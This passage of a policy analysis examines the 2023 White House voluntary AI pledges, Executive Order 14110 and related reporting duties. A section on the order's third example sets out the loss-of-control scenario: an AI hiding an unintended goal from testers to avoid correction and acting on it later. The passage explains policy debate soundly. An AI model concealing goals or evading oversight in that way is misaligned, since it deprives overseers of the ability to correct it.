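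Supporters of open release argue that it makes companies more accountable and lets many outsiders look for flaws. Meta released some of its best models this way while most of the other signatories did not, and Ee and O'Brien were unsurprised that the seven had reached no common position. But the resulting pledge is odd, because a company must protect a dangerous model's weights from theft but may publish them once it has "considered" the risks. In July 2023 published models were weaker than the best closed ones, so this gap was less urgent than it would be for the more powerful models that the warnings were about.

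### The other six pledges

The companies promised to share information with each other and with governments about safety risks, "dangerous or emergent capabilities" and attempts to get around safeguards, and to set up or join a forum for this purpose. Five days after the announcement, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for this kind of cooperation. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Ee and O'Brien thought the White House's backing might calm fears that competition law would stop rival companies from working together on safety.

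The companies also promised to reward outsiders who found weaknesses, through prizes or existing "bug bounty" programs, which pay people to report security flaws. Michael Depp of CNAS warned that publishing a flaw in an open model may mostly help attackers, because users run their own copies and the company cannot fix the flaw for everybody, as it can when the model runs on its own servers.

The labeling pledge covered watermarks or records of origin for AI-generated audio and images. The pause letter had also asked for watermarks. The pledge left out text, and therefore written propaganda, one of the dangers raised in the letter. Withers called the omission of text a missed opportunity because the most powerful systems mainly produced text, but he also noted that people can defeat most watermarks by paraphrasing or editing.

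The companies agreed to publish a report on each significant new model within scope, covering its abilities, limits, appropriate uses, safety evaluations and effects on fairness. They could withhold details of dangerous capabilities if publishing them would be irresponsible. This commitment comes closest to a duty that outsiders can check, because they can see whether a report has been published.

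The remaining two commitments are looser. The companies said they would prioritize research on societal risks, including bias and privacy, and committed "generally" to protecting children and advancing AI safety research. They also agreed to "develop and deploy frontier AI systems" to help with problems such as cancer and climate change. Seven of the main developers thus promised the president that they would keep building the most advanced systems, four months after the pause letter asked them to stop for six months.

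### Which models the pledges covered

Under a scope clause near the top, any pledge that refers to particular models covers only those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The clause gives GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and, for images, DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier. It therefore excluded every model that was publicly available on the day of the announcement.

Five of the eight pledges, those on red-teaming, model weights, bounties, watermarks and public reports, apply only to certain models. The other three, on information sharing, research and society's greatest challenges, do not depend on particular models.

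The word "current" is ambiguous. If it refers to July 2023, the pledges cover every later model that is better than GPT-4, which within a few years would include most new models from large companies. If it refers to the time of each release, the pledges cover only a model that beats everything on the market, and a company that always came second would never have to test anything. The examples fit the first reading better, but a company could defend the second.

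In September the White House changed the clause to cover models more powerful than the signing company's own most advanced model. This is stricter for a smaller developer such as Cohere, because the clause covers each improvement on its best model even if GPT-4 is far more powerful. The September text does not indicate whether the first seven companies had accepted the new wording.

Fist defended the narrow scope on practical grounds, arguing that so many people can build specialized systems that getting promises from all of them would be nearly impossible, whereas a handful of companies could build the next GPT-4. The pause letter had likewise applied only to systems more powerful than GPT-4. But some specialized tools are dangerous, such as the medicine-discovery tool that produced chemical weapons. Under the July wording, a company that released a similar tool would have had no duty to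 red-team it.

### What the companies did not promise

The table compares the main requests in the two warnings with the text of July 2023.

| What the signatories wanted | What the companies promised |
|---|---|
| A pause of at least six months in training the most powerful systems | Nothing; they promised to develop frontier systems |
| Shared safety protocols with independent audits | Red-teaming partly by outside experts, with no common standard |
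| Regulators and tracking of large pools of computing power | Nothing on computing power; information sharing in general |
| Protection against leaks of models | Security for unreleased weights |
| Watermarks for synthetic content | Watermarks or records of origin for audio and images |
| Legal liability for harm | Nothing |
| Priority for reducing the risk of extinction | Tests for weapons-related abilities and self-replication |

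The commitments also omit licensing, which Altman favored. Companies could hardly have licensed themselves, and no law authorized the White House to license them. But the seven companies could have agreed that summer to limit training compute without any law. Such a limit would have been hard to verify and might have raised competition-law problems, but OpenAI had already suggested the idea.

Most of the text is selective reframing. Officials turned the demand for restraint into a set of product-safety practices and named Americans as the people to protect. Only the red-teaming list explicitly includes part of the extinction debate. The White House used no legal power to obtain the pledges, so they cannot count as a limited extraordinary measure.

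### A bridge to regulation

Officials called the pledges "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations" and wrote that AI would require "new laws, rules, oversight, and enforcement". The White House's September fact sheet described them as a bridge to government action. In July Jeff Zients, Biden's chief of staff, said the administration would ask Congress for the authority to hold companies accountable. He also said social media had shown that the government must not fall behind the technology.

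The companies stated that they intended the pledges "to remain in effect until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". The pledges therefore had no fixed end date and would not expire when public attention faded or a president left office. But a weak regulation could replace a stronger promise, as long as it covered the same subjects. The companies also stated only an intention, which left them free to change their minds.

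The executive order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to report some of their test results to the government. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the companies' promises, which had no legal force, remained in place. He probably could not have cancelled them, because the companies had made them voluntarily.

### Could the Federal Trade Commission have enforced them?

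The White House announced no penalty for a company that broke its commitments, but several lawyers saw a possible one in section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act, which forbids unfair or deceptive business practices. Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) warned that a company that broke its public promise could face FTC action. Kelley Drye went further and predicted that the agency would probably find ways to enforce the pledges.

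Kelley Drye's argument starts from the fact that senior people from each company publicly affirmed the principles at the White House, and several companies repeated them to their own customers. OpenAI, for example, posted the full text on its website in *Moving AI governance forward*. The FTC has acted against companies that falsely claimed to follow voluntary principles, including the Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield programs for transferring Europeans' personal data to the United States. It also judges a statement by the overall impression it leaves on an ordinary consumer, so vague drafting is not a complete defense. State attorneys general have nearly identical powers.

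This is persuasive for the promises to test models and publish reports, which Kelley Drye singled out as specific enough to act on, but weaker for the rest. Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* explains that deception requires a material statement that is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. A statement is material if it is likely to affect what people buy or do, and few people choose a chatbot because of its maker's insider-threat program. The Safe Harbor companies had also claimed to be following the rules at the time, while the AI companies mostly described what they would do for future models. A company worried about a lawsuit could announce that it was withdrawing a pledge, and breaking the pledge after that would not be deceptive.

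An FTC investigation would have had a great advantage over outside criticism because the agency can demand internal documents. The FTC did claim broad authority. According to MediaPost's *FTC Warns AI Companies To Keep Privacy Promises*, it said companies that sell access to models must keep their commitments to customers "regardless of how or where the commitment was made", though that warning was mainly about customer data. The targets of Operation AI Comply, a group of AI cases the FTC announced under its chair Lina Khan, included a tool for writing fake reviews and a service marketed as an "AI Lawyer". These were ordinary consumer frauds unrelated to the White House pledges.

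The FTC can still act against deceptive claims, but its priorities have changed. On 1 July 2026 it proposed a policy statement on AI companies that secretly steer their systems' answers away from accuracy. According to Holland & Knight (2026), the approach fits the Trump administration's aim of limiting legal theories that might hold back AI while keeping the power to police deception. Someone could still bring a case over a false claim about safety testing, but it would punish the company for misleading its customers. The danger to everybody else would be relevant only because the false claim was about it.

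### Did the companies keep their word?

The most thorough check is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* by Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025). They broke the eight pledges into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the text, such as whether a company limits access to model weights to the staff who need it, and applied them to all 16 signatories. A company scored a point only if its own published material, up to 31 December 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator required. For indicators about a particular model, they looked at the company's flagship.

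Two of the researchers scored every item independently, and the whole team settled the disagreements. The two agreed on 363 of the 480 items, or 76%. This is a moderate level of agreement, since two people answering yes or no at random would agree about half the time. The researchers attributed much of the disagreement to the vague wording of the pledges.

OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). IBM scored 53%, Nvidia and Salesforce 50%, and Cohere 43%. Adobe, Inflection, Scale AI and Stability AI each scored about 37%. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cutoff, scored 13%. The average was a little over 50%.

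| Pledge | Average score | Companies with full marks |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 35% | Anthropic, OpenAI |
| Information sharing | 53% | Anthropic, OpenAI |
| Security of model weights | 17% or 23% | None, or Palantir |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | 34% | Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| Marking AI-generated content | 92% | 14 of the 16 |
| Public reports | 64% | Anthropic |
| Research on societal risks | 55% | Google |
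| Society's greatest challenges | 35% | None |

The paper gives two figures for model weights, 17% and 23%, only because it scores Palantir inconsistently. The introduction lists Palantir among eleven companies with no points for weights, but the detailed tables give it all three points, which also raises its overall score from 37% to 47%. The 17% figure is more likely to be right, because the researchers also write that no company received full marks for this pledge. With either figure, the pledge has the worst result of the eight.

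The high score for marking content is partly due to the scoring method, which automatically gave full marks to companies that made no audio or image models, such as Anthropic. The eight companies that did make such models averaged 84%, still the best result for any pledge.

The most informative indicator for the dangers in the extinction warnings is whether a company's red-teaming covered all five subjects on the White House list. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned that point. Amazon, for example, described several rounds of testing for safety, security and fairness but published no evidence of tests for self-replication. OpenAI and Anthropic were also the only companies to show that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute, a federal testing body created after the pledges, access to their models.

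These scores measure public evidence, so a company may have received a zero only because it did not disclose what it had done. The companies had promised to publish information only in the pledge on public reports. Secrecy about how they protect model weights is sensible, since a detailed account of the security measures would help a thief. But the researchers found that for each of the three indicators on weights, at least one company had disclosed enough to earn the point, so the others could probably have disclosed more.

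A high score can also mislead, because the indicators record whether a practice exists and not how well a company carries it out. OpenAI received full marks for red-teaming, yet Transformer cited a Washington Post report that the company had rushed its internal testing of GPT-4o through in a single week. One insider told the Post that OpenAI had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe. OpenAI also received full marks for rewarding reports of flaws, although Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, had complained in mid-2024 that its bounty program excluded problems with the models themselves. Either the company had improved by December or the two assessments used different standards.

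The July signatories scored 69% on average and the September signatories 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the pledges suited the July companies' business from the start. This seems right, since it makes little sense to grade a company on protecting model weights if it hardly trains models.

None of this shows that the pledges changed what companies did. In July 2024 MIT Technology Review asked the seven original signatories what they had done, and six replied. The Benton Institute's *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago* (2024), a summary of the article, reported more red-teaming and watermarking but no clear sign of what the pledges had changed. Wang and colleagues wanted future pledges to require a public report after six months, partly so that readers could tell new practices from existing ones.

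### Were voluntary pledges worth having?

The best argument for the pledges is speed. Congress had passed no comparable law, and several people told Transformer that a voluntary scheme let policymakers see prototypes of rules in action before writing them. Scharre called the pledges a valuable first step, provided binding regulation came next. WilmerHale noted their broad wording and lack of enforcement but considered them the administration's most serious step so far toward a regulatory structure.

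Ee and O'Brien were unsure whether the pledges would be "a building block for or a blocker to regulation". The pledges could plausibly help legislators by showing what companies already accepted as reasonable. They could also reduce the pressure for legislation, because a president who has just announced a safety agreement has less need to ask for an unpopular law. The pledges did not stop the administration from working on the executive order, but a year later Transformer described voluntary commitments as the main way American AI safety measures took effect.

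Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, accepted voluntary testing as a start but told Transformer that "eventually we're going to need external assessments with teeth". This is the stronger position for dangers as grave as those in the May statement. A company that skips a fairness report does limited damage, and critics can shame it into doing better next year. But if a company skips the self-replication test on a model that can replicate itself, public criticism afterwards may do little good.

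Voluntary pledges also cover only the companies that agree to them. FedScoop reported that no one had publicly identified xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, as a signatory, and that it was unclear whether the White House had asked it to sign. Musk had signed the pause letter in March 2023.

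## Executive Order 14110 and where it mentions catastrophe

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, a little over three months after the first companies made their pledges at the White House. The official text, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), fills 36 pages of the Federal Register. Political Wire's *The Politics of Biden's New AI Order* (2023) quotes Politico, which called the 111-page White House version a "laundry list of priorities" that drew support from both the technology industry and its critics. Politico also suspected the White House of using the order's size to "paper over" tension between rival AI factions in Washington, some of them influential in the Democratic Party.

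### The eight principles

Biden set out eight principles for federal AI policy, and each has its own section of instructions to agencies. The table gives the approximate length of each section in the Federal Register.

| Principle | Section | Pages | An example of the instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and security | 4 | 8½ | Build tools to test models for nuclear, biological and chemical dangers |
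| Innovation and competition | 5 | 5½ | Speed up visas for AI researchers |
| Workers | 6 | 1 | Report on how to support people who lose jobs to AI |
| Equity and civil rights | 7 | 3 | Report on AI in sentencing, parole and policing |
| Consumers, patients, passengers and students | 8 | 3 | Track clinical errors that AI causes |
| Privacy | 9 | 1 | Review the personal data that agencies buy from brokers |
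| The government's own use of AI | 10 | 5½ | Appoint a chief AI officer in each agency |
| Leadership abroad | 11 | 1½ | Plan for promoting global AI standards |

Section 4, on safety, has the largest share of the instructions, a little under 30%. Only part of it concerns the most capable models, which were the subject of the pause letter. Developers' duty to report on such models, which Biden imposed under the Defense Production Act, takes up less than a page. The section also covers labels for AI-generated images, the protection of critical infrastructure and reviews of sensitive government data. Competition takes up little more than a page of Section 5, and the rest of that section deals with visas, research money, patents, health care and the electricity grid.

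Almost all of the instructions bind federal agencies only. The president has less authority over independent regulators such as the Federal Trade Commission, so the order "encouraged" them to act. The Commerce Department had 90 days to impose the reporting duty, but the National Institute of Standards and Technology had 270 days to write guidelines for red-teaming. The Transportation Secretary had 30 days to direct a council to work on AI in transport. An official told reporters that the safety and security items had the earliest deadlines, according to an Associated Press story in Fortune (2023), but this was only partly true.

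Much of the order continued work begun before the warnings. In its principle on civil rights, Biden promised to build on the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, the AI Risk Management Framework and his own February 2023 order on racial equity. He also told the Office of Management and Budget to draw on the Blueprint and the framework in setting minimum safeguards that agencies must apply when their own AI systems affect people's rights or safety. Some of the Blueprint's contents, which had no legal force in 2022, thus became rules for the government. The main new element was a legal category for dangerous general-purpose models, which the drafters created in Sections 3 and 4.

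### The reasons Biden gave

Section 1, the statement of purpose, begins with AI's "extraordinary potential for both promise and peril". Biden then warned that irresponsible use could worsen disinformation, fraud and unfair treatment, put people out of work or leave them with less power at work, reduce competition and "pose risks to national security". This list touches on two of the pause letter's four questions, on propaganda and on jobs, but not on the other two, about nonhuman minds that might replace people and losing control of civilization.

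The order also locates the danger differently from the letter. Biden blamed "irresponsible use", whereas the letter's signatories were worried about building the systems at all. He wrote that AI would "exacerbate" most of the harms, which means they already existed. Later in the section he wrote that AI reflects the principles of its builders and users, and the data that went into it. The fear of losing control of AI is roughly the opposite, that a system may end up with goals that none of its builders or users chose, even if their principles and data were good.

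Biden adopted the urgency of the warnings, giving the matter "the highest urgency" and citing the speed at which AI was advancing. But he concluded that this speed required the United States "to lead" for the sake of its security, economy and society, while the letter's signatories had concluded that developers should stop for six months. In a similarly worded fact sheet, the White House announced "the most sweeping actions ever taken to protect Americans" from AI's potential risks. Keegan (2023) annotated the fact sheet for The Markup, a technology news site, in *The Problems Biden's AI Order Must Address*.

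The order does not contain the words "existential", "extinction", "catastrophic", "catastrophe" or "humanity". "Pandemic" appears only in the name of a White House office.

The order has one indirect link to catastrophe. Biden told the Department of Homeland Security to build the AI Risk Management Framework into safety guidelines for the owners of critical infrastructure, and told other officials to work on making those guidelines, or parts of them, mandatory. The framework advises stopping work safely on a system that presents catastrophic risks. A power company might therefore have been pressured to follow this advice, but the instruction was not aimed at the laboratories that build the most powerful models.

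### The definition of a dual-use foundation model

"Dual-use" usually describes technology with both civilian and military uses. Under Section 3(k), a dual-use foundation model has several features. Its developers train it on broad data, generally by self-supervision, a method in which a model learns by predicting parts of its own data, such as the next word in a sentence. It has at least tens of billions of parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training, and it works in a wide range of contexts. It must also perform very well, or be easy to modify so that it performs very well, at tasks that pose "a serious risk" to the country's security, its economy, or the health or safety of the public. The drafters gave three examples:

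- The model makes it substantially easier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.
- The model enables powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws in a wide range of targets.
- The model permits "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation".

The order's definition of a dual-use foundation model introduces its examples with "such as by," so other serious risks could also count. It also covers harmless models that someone could easily make harmful and models with safeguards meant to block dangerous uses. This closes a loophole, because safeguards can be removed, as they had been from Llama 2.

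The definition is narrower for specialized systems. The medicine-discovery tool that proposed chemical weapons would probably not have qualified, because it was neither general nor trained on broad data. The drafters covered some specialized biological models separately, with a lower computing-power threshold in the reporting rule.

Unlike the companies' red-teaming list of July 2023, the definition leaves out bias and the control of physical systems. It also names the loss of human control, a danger the list only implied by including self-replication.

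### How much of the warnings the third example takes in

The drafters most likely meant the phrase about evading human control to describe a model that deceives the people supervising it. The phrase could also describe a criminal who uses a model to hide from the authorities, and the first two examples support this reading because they are about people misusing a model. But people do not usually describe a smuggler as evading "human control", and the phrase makes much better sense if the thing escaping control is not human.

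If so, the example is close to the center of the argument about losing control. Researchers who fear this outcome often describe it in stages. A capable system acquires a goal its developers did not intend, and conceals it during testing because they would correct the system if they found out. Later, when people can no longer easily stop the system, it acts on the goal. The third example covers the concealment stage, when a test might catch the problem.

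The definition does not cover the final stage, in which people permanently lose control and perhaps die. The drafters described the danger as a risk to the nation's security, economy, health or safety, although an uncontrollable AI system would endanger other countries just as much. The definition also sets no scale for the harm beyond "serious", so it might cover both a model that hid a minor fault from its testers and one that could overpower a government.

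A legal definition has to give officials something they can check. An evaluator can test whether a model deceives its supervisors, but nobody can test whether it will cause human extinction. The omission of extinction from Section 3(k) is therefore weak evidence about what the drafters believed. Its omission from Section 1 is stronger evidence, because Biden could have given any reason for the order there.

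The instructions to agencies also indicate how seriously the drafters took each example. The instructions on weapons fill almost two pages. The Department of Homeland Security had to assess how people might misuse AI to make them and recommend, among other things, options for "regulating or overseeing the training" of dangerous models. This is the closest Biden came to the pause letter's demand for control over training. The Defense Department had to have the National Academies, which advise the government on science, conduct a separate study of biological risks. On cyberattacks, agencies had to assess the weak points of critical infrastructure and test AI for finding flaws in government software.

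No agency had to study or report on how AI might evade human control. The Energy Department's new testing tools had to be able to assess "near-term extrapolations" of what AI could do, but the minimum list of dangers for these tools ran from nuclear weapons to energy security and did not include loss of control. The National Institute of Standards and Technology could have covered deception in its guidelines for testing dual-use models, since the order's definition of those models mentions it, but Biden did not require it to. The closest requirement elsewhere in the order was an interim reporting rule under which companies had to tell the government about any tests for self-replication.

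The third example is therefore a partial acceptance of the warnings, because the order uses the loss of human control to help justify a legal duty. But the order describes the danger as one to national security, and the agencies worked almost entirely on the other two examples.

### Who drafted the order

Bruce Reed, a White House deputy chief of staff, oversaw national AI policy under Biden, according to Tech Policy Press' *Bruce Reed*. Biden also assigned the deputy chief of staff for policy, Reed's post, to chair a new White House AI Council with 28 other named officials. Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser on AI, and Arati Prabhakar, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, were also closely involved. Aides told ABC News that former President Barack Obama helped draft the order (Landers and Barr, 2023, *How Obama helped President Biden draft the AI executive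 order*).

Biden took a personal interest in the order. On 26 October he reviewed the final draft with his aides in a meeting scheduled for 30 minutes that lasted 70, according to the Associated Press. Reed said that Biden had seen fake AI images of himself and his dog, and had learned that software could clone a voice from three seconds of speech. The reporters traced the order's emphasis on watermarks to these experiences and to Biden's concern that swindlers would call older people in a relative's voice. Reed also recalled watching the latest "Mission: Impossible" film, in which a rogue AI sinks a submarine, with Biden at Camp David. He said that if Biden had not already been worried about AI, "he saw plenty more to worry about". The film had shown Biden a fictional loss of control of AI, but the worries that the reporters connected to particular provisions were about fakes and fraud.

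Levy (2024), in *The Behind the Scenes Techno-Wizardry of Arati Prabhakar*, begins the story with Prabhakar showing Biden AI on a laptop in the Oval Office in March 2023, and attributes the order to the shock of ChatGPT. This supports the view that the chatbot did more than the open letters to start the process. Labor and civil rights groups also pressed the White House to address what the Associated Press called AI's "real-world harms". Their influence helps explain why most of the order does not concern the most powerful models.

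People worried about catastrophe had influence too. In a hostile letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), Senator Ted Cruz cited Politico's reporting that staff of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, gave the White House substantial drafts, especially for Section 4. RAND's spokesperson said it had only made initial recommendations for some provisions. RAND had received $16 million that year from Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with AI risk. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* reports that the same foundation gave $97 million between 2019 and 2021 to the Georgetown research center where Buchanan and RAND's president, Jason Matheny, had worked.

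Funding does not prove control, and Cruz's larger claim, that the administration wanted to censor Americans' speech, has little to do with the text of Section 4. But RAND's involvement plausibly explains why that section is so much closer to the warnings than the rest of the order. If RAND's staff did argue from the danger of extinction, the published text does not include that argument.

### Two studies of the order's language

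Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells analyzed 25 texts by American government bodies, technical organizations and media outlets, including Executive Order 14110. They coded the texts by attaching thematic labels to passages, then counted the labels. They took their first labels from securitization theory, added more after an initial round of reading and ended with 30.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells found that "risk" made up 42.24% of all codings in the order and "regulation" 20.32%. They compared the order with a report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a body that advised the president and Congress.

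| Label | Executive Order 14110 | National security commission |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation | 20.32% | 3.34% |
| Militarization | 1.60% | 10.67% |

The commission's report also mentioned China 696 times. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells classify the report as threat-based and the order as mainly risk-based. They still consider the order somewhat exceptional, because Biden treated AI differently from other risks and named national security as something to protect. They found that scientists' joint statements used "catastrophic" with an urgency they did not see in domestic government documents. Consistent with this, the order does not use the word.

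The gap in "militarization" is less informative than it looks. A national security commission will naturally write more about armies than a president instructing every department will. Biden also left military uses of AI out of most of the order and assigned them to a later memorandum, so the low figure partly reflects how the drafters divided the work. The figure for "risk" may be somewhat inflated if the coders counted names, since the word appears in the AI Risk Management Framework and in the title for the agencies that protect critical infrastructure.

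Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, used software to compare official AI texts from the United States, the European Union and China, including the order. They drew a network for each place, in which terms are points and a line joins terms that tend to occur close together. To find these pairs, they moved a window of 15 tokens (words or fixed phrases) through the texts and calculated a score for each pair of terms *x* and *y*:

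NPMI(*x*, *y*) = log₂ [P(*x*, *y*) / (P(*x*) P(*y*))] ÷ −log₂ P(*x*, *y*)

P(*x*) is the share of windows that contain *x*, and P(*x*, *y*) is the share that contain both terms. The score is zero if the terms appear together only as often as chance would predict, and approaches 1 if they always do.

In the American network, "risk" was the best-connected term, linked to about 39% of the others. The terms closest to "safety" were "robustness" (0.383) and "reliability" (0.342). In the European texts the closest was "health", and in the Chinese texts it was "stability". Guo and Zhang conclude that American officials treat safety as an engineering property, a matter of how well a system works under stress. This would be an important finding about the order, because a perfectly reliable model could still help someone make a weapon.

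However, the evidence for the American result is weak. A word that occurs once falls inside 15 windows, and "robustness" falls inside only 15 in the whole American collection, so it seems to occur just once, near the word "safety". The same is true of "reliability". The collection also seems to consist largely of documents other than the order. It contains "automated system" 209 times and "safety" only 26 times, but "automated systems" appears just a handful of times in the order. The phrase is typical of the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights.

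Word counts can show that a vocabulary is missing and help compare texts of the same kind, but they are a poor guide to legal force. The clause on evading human control is 14 words long and would hardly change the counts in either study, yet it is part of the definition on which the reporting duty depends. The instructions on visas are many times longer and place no duty on any AI company. Counts also reveal little about what agency staff believe about extinction, since federal agencies routinely use the word "risk" whatever their staff think.

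### The report on open model weights

In Section 4.6, Biden asked the Commerce Department to consult the public and report within 270 days on dual-use models whose weights are widely available, such as those a developer has posted online. The companies had left this question open in July 2023, when they promised to protect weights from theft but kept the right to publish them. Biden acknowledged "substantial benefits to innovation, but also substantial security risks", and asked for recommendations on policy and regulation.

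The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, the part of the Commerce Department that advises on communications policy, published its report at the end of July 2024. It recommended that the government not restrict open weights for the time being, but collect evidence about the most capable open models, evaluate it regularly and be ready to act if the dangers grew. The agency based its judgment on marginal risk, meaning the danger that open weights add to what people can already do with closed models, search engines and other tools. It thought the evidence was too weak either to justify restrictions or to rule them out for the future.

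The argument for waiting is that restrictions would certainly harm researchers and small companies, while the danger was uncertain. Monitoring works well for a product that its maker can withdraw, but nobody can recall weights after people have copied them, so officials who learn that a published model is dangerous will be too late to withdraw it. The agency's answer depends on finding dangers first in weaker or closed models, which is possible as long as open models lag behind and somebody tests the leading models thoroughly.

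The agency's report also put the burden of proof on the government, which would have to show that a class of models was dangerous before it limited their release. The pause letter's signatories had wanted developers to show that a system was safe before they built it. Putting the burden on the government is common in software regulation but odd for a technology that one believes might cause extinction.

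### The national security memorandum

Section 4.8 required the national security adviser and the deputy chief of staff for policy to prepare a memorandum on AI for the military and intelligence agencies. The memorandum had to guide the "continued adoption" of AI for national security, with safeguards for people's rights and safety, and address adversaries' use of AI. It did not have to address loss of control.

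Biden signed the memorandum on 24 October 2024. Its three goals were for the United States to lead the world in developing safe, secure and trustworthy AI, to use AI for national security, and to build international rules for the technology. Biden made countering the theft of American AI secrets a high priority for the intelligence agencies and wanted the government to help companies get the chips and electricity they needed. These measures fit the national framing that worried Sears.

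The memorandum nevertheless contains a more specific answer to the warnings than the order does. It directed the US AI Safety Institute to seek voluntary tests of at least two leading models before their release. The tests had to cover help with cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons, as the order's definition suggests. They also had to cover a model's ability to carry out malicious behavior autonomously and to automate the development of other models with such abilities. The last ability matters to people who fear losing control of AI, because systems that build their own successors could improve faster than humans can check them.

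A framework that accompanied the memorandum also barred agencies from using AI to remove humans from decisions about launching nuclear weapons, but this rule covered only the government's use of its own systems. Tests of companies' models remained voluntary, and the memorandum did not require developers to hold back a model that failed them.

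## The duty to report to the government under the Defense Production Act

Section 4.2(a) was the only part of Executive Order 14110 that placed a legal duty on the companies building the most capable AI models. It gave the Commerce Department 90 days to require them to report their training plans, security measures and test results to the government. Biden relied on the authority of the Defense Production Act of 1950, which presidents had mostly used to speed up production of weapons, fuel and medical supplies. Critics called the requirement an abuse of a wartime law, while Commerce officials described it as a survey.

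### What companies had to report

The duty applied to companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" potential dual-use foundation models, the order's term for large general-purpose models that pose, or could easily pose, a serious security risk. The words "potential" and "intent" were sensible because nobody can be sure a model is dangerous until it exists, so a duty limited to proven dangers would have started too late. Until Commerce set its own technical conditions, the computing power used in training determined which models counted.

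Under the text in the Federal Register, a company had to tell the government about:

- Its ongoing and planned training of such models, including how it protected the training from "sophisticated threats", both physical and digital.
- Who owned and held the weights of the models, and how it protected them.
- The results of red-teaming, and what the company had done to meet safety objectives, such as changing the model after a bad result.

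Biden also required any company, person or organization that acquired, developed or possessed a large enough cluster of computers for AI training to report its existence, location and total computing power, even if it never trained a model of its own. This nearly met the request by the pause letter's signatories that governments track large pools of computing power.

Companies would eventually have to report red-team results under guidelines from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. In the meantime, they had to report the results of "any red-team testing that the company has conducted" on four subjects: help for non-state actors seeking biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, the use of software or tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. These closely match four of the five subjects on the companies' red-teaming list of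 July 2023, which also included bias and chemical and radiological weapons.

The order only partly codified the July pledges, although Roll Call's *Biden compels AI companies to share safety data* (2023) described it as codifying them. The companies had promised to test their models, but Biden ordered them only to report on the tests they ran. A company that had never checked whether its model could copy itself had nothing to report about it, so a careful developer had more to disclose than a careless one. The problem was probably tolerable with so few companies involved, since officials would also have learned something from a leading laboratory's empty answer.

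The reporting duty Biden imposed also went further than the companies' pledges, in which they had promised to red-team only models meant for public release. The duty began when a company planned a training run and applied whether or not the company meant to release the model. Officials could therefore learn of a powerful model that a company kept for internal use.

### What the duty could not do

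A company did not need the government's approval to start a training run, switch on a cluster or release a model. Section 4.2(a) set no waiting period between a report and a release and no standard that a model had to meet, and it gave Commerce no power to order changes. If a company reported that its model could guide a novice through making a pathogen, the section allowed officials only to read the report and ask further questions.

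Officials would have had other ways to respond. A call from the White House to a chief executive would probably have delayed most releases, at least the first time, and a president with alarming test results would have had a better case for a new law. But complying with any request to delay a release would have been voluntary, like the pledges.

Officials tended to describe the duty as stronger than it was. When Biden signed the order, the White House claimed that its measures would "ensure AI systems are safe, secure, and trustworthy before companies make them public" (Shaw, 2024, *State AGs warn Biden AI order could centralize control over tech*). Three months later Buchanan, Biden's adviser on AI, told an interviewer that officials wanted to know that systems were safe before release, and that the president had been clear that "companies need to meet that bar" (Carrier Management, 2024).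 The order set no standard that a model had to meet, so a company could have complied fully by reporting that its model had failed every test, and then released it.

### The powers in the Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Act in 1950, soon after the Korean War began, and modeled it on the emergency powers of the Second World War. It originally let the executive fix wages and set price ceilings as well as direct production. Congress repealed four of the seven original titles in 2009, and the other three remain:

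- Title I lets the president require companies to fill orders for national defense before their other orders.
- Title III lets the government expand the production of essential goods through loans, loan guarantees and subsidies.
- Title VII contains a mixture of powers. The president can block foreign takeovers, let competitors make agreements that antitrust law would otherwise forbid, and demand information.

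Each of these powers has to serve the "national defense", a term that Congress has repeatedly widened. *Executive Orders on AI* (Mehra, 2025) recounts that the term first covered only military and atomic energy work. Congress added energy production in 1980, disaster preparation in 1994, and the protection of critical infrastructure after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Presidents have also used the Act for civilian projects. Gerald Ford used it to speed up construction of the Trans-Alaska pipeline, and Jimmy Carter used it to fund research into synthetic fuels. Congress has reauthorized the Act 53 times, according to *The AI Executive Order*, an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

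Most people who had heard of the Act by 2023 knew it from the pandemic, when presidents relied mainly on Title I to change what companies made or whom they served first. Donald Trump directed General Motors and General Electric to make ventilators, and told the Federal Emergency Management Agency to acquire masks from companies such as 3M. Biden used the Act to speed up vaccine production. In 2022, after contamination closed a large baby-formula plant, he required suppliers of key ingredients to serve formula makers first.

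For the AI order, Biden used the much milder information power in Title VII. According to the U.S. Code's *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*, the president may obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", require reports, inspect records and premises, and take sworn testimony from anyone. He may do so as far as is "necessary or appropriate" to administer or enforce the Act. In 2003 Congress specified that the power includes gathering information for studies of whether American industry can support the national defense.

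Congress also limited the power. Before using it, officials must define the scope and purpose of their inquiry and make sure that no federal agency already has adequate data. They may not publish information that a company asks them to keep confidential, unless the president determines that secrecy would harm the national defense. An official who willfully leaks such information faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both, the same maximum penalty as a company that willfully refuses to provide it.

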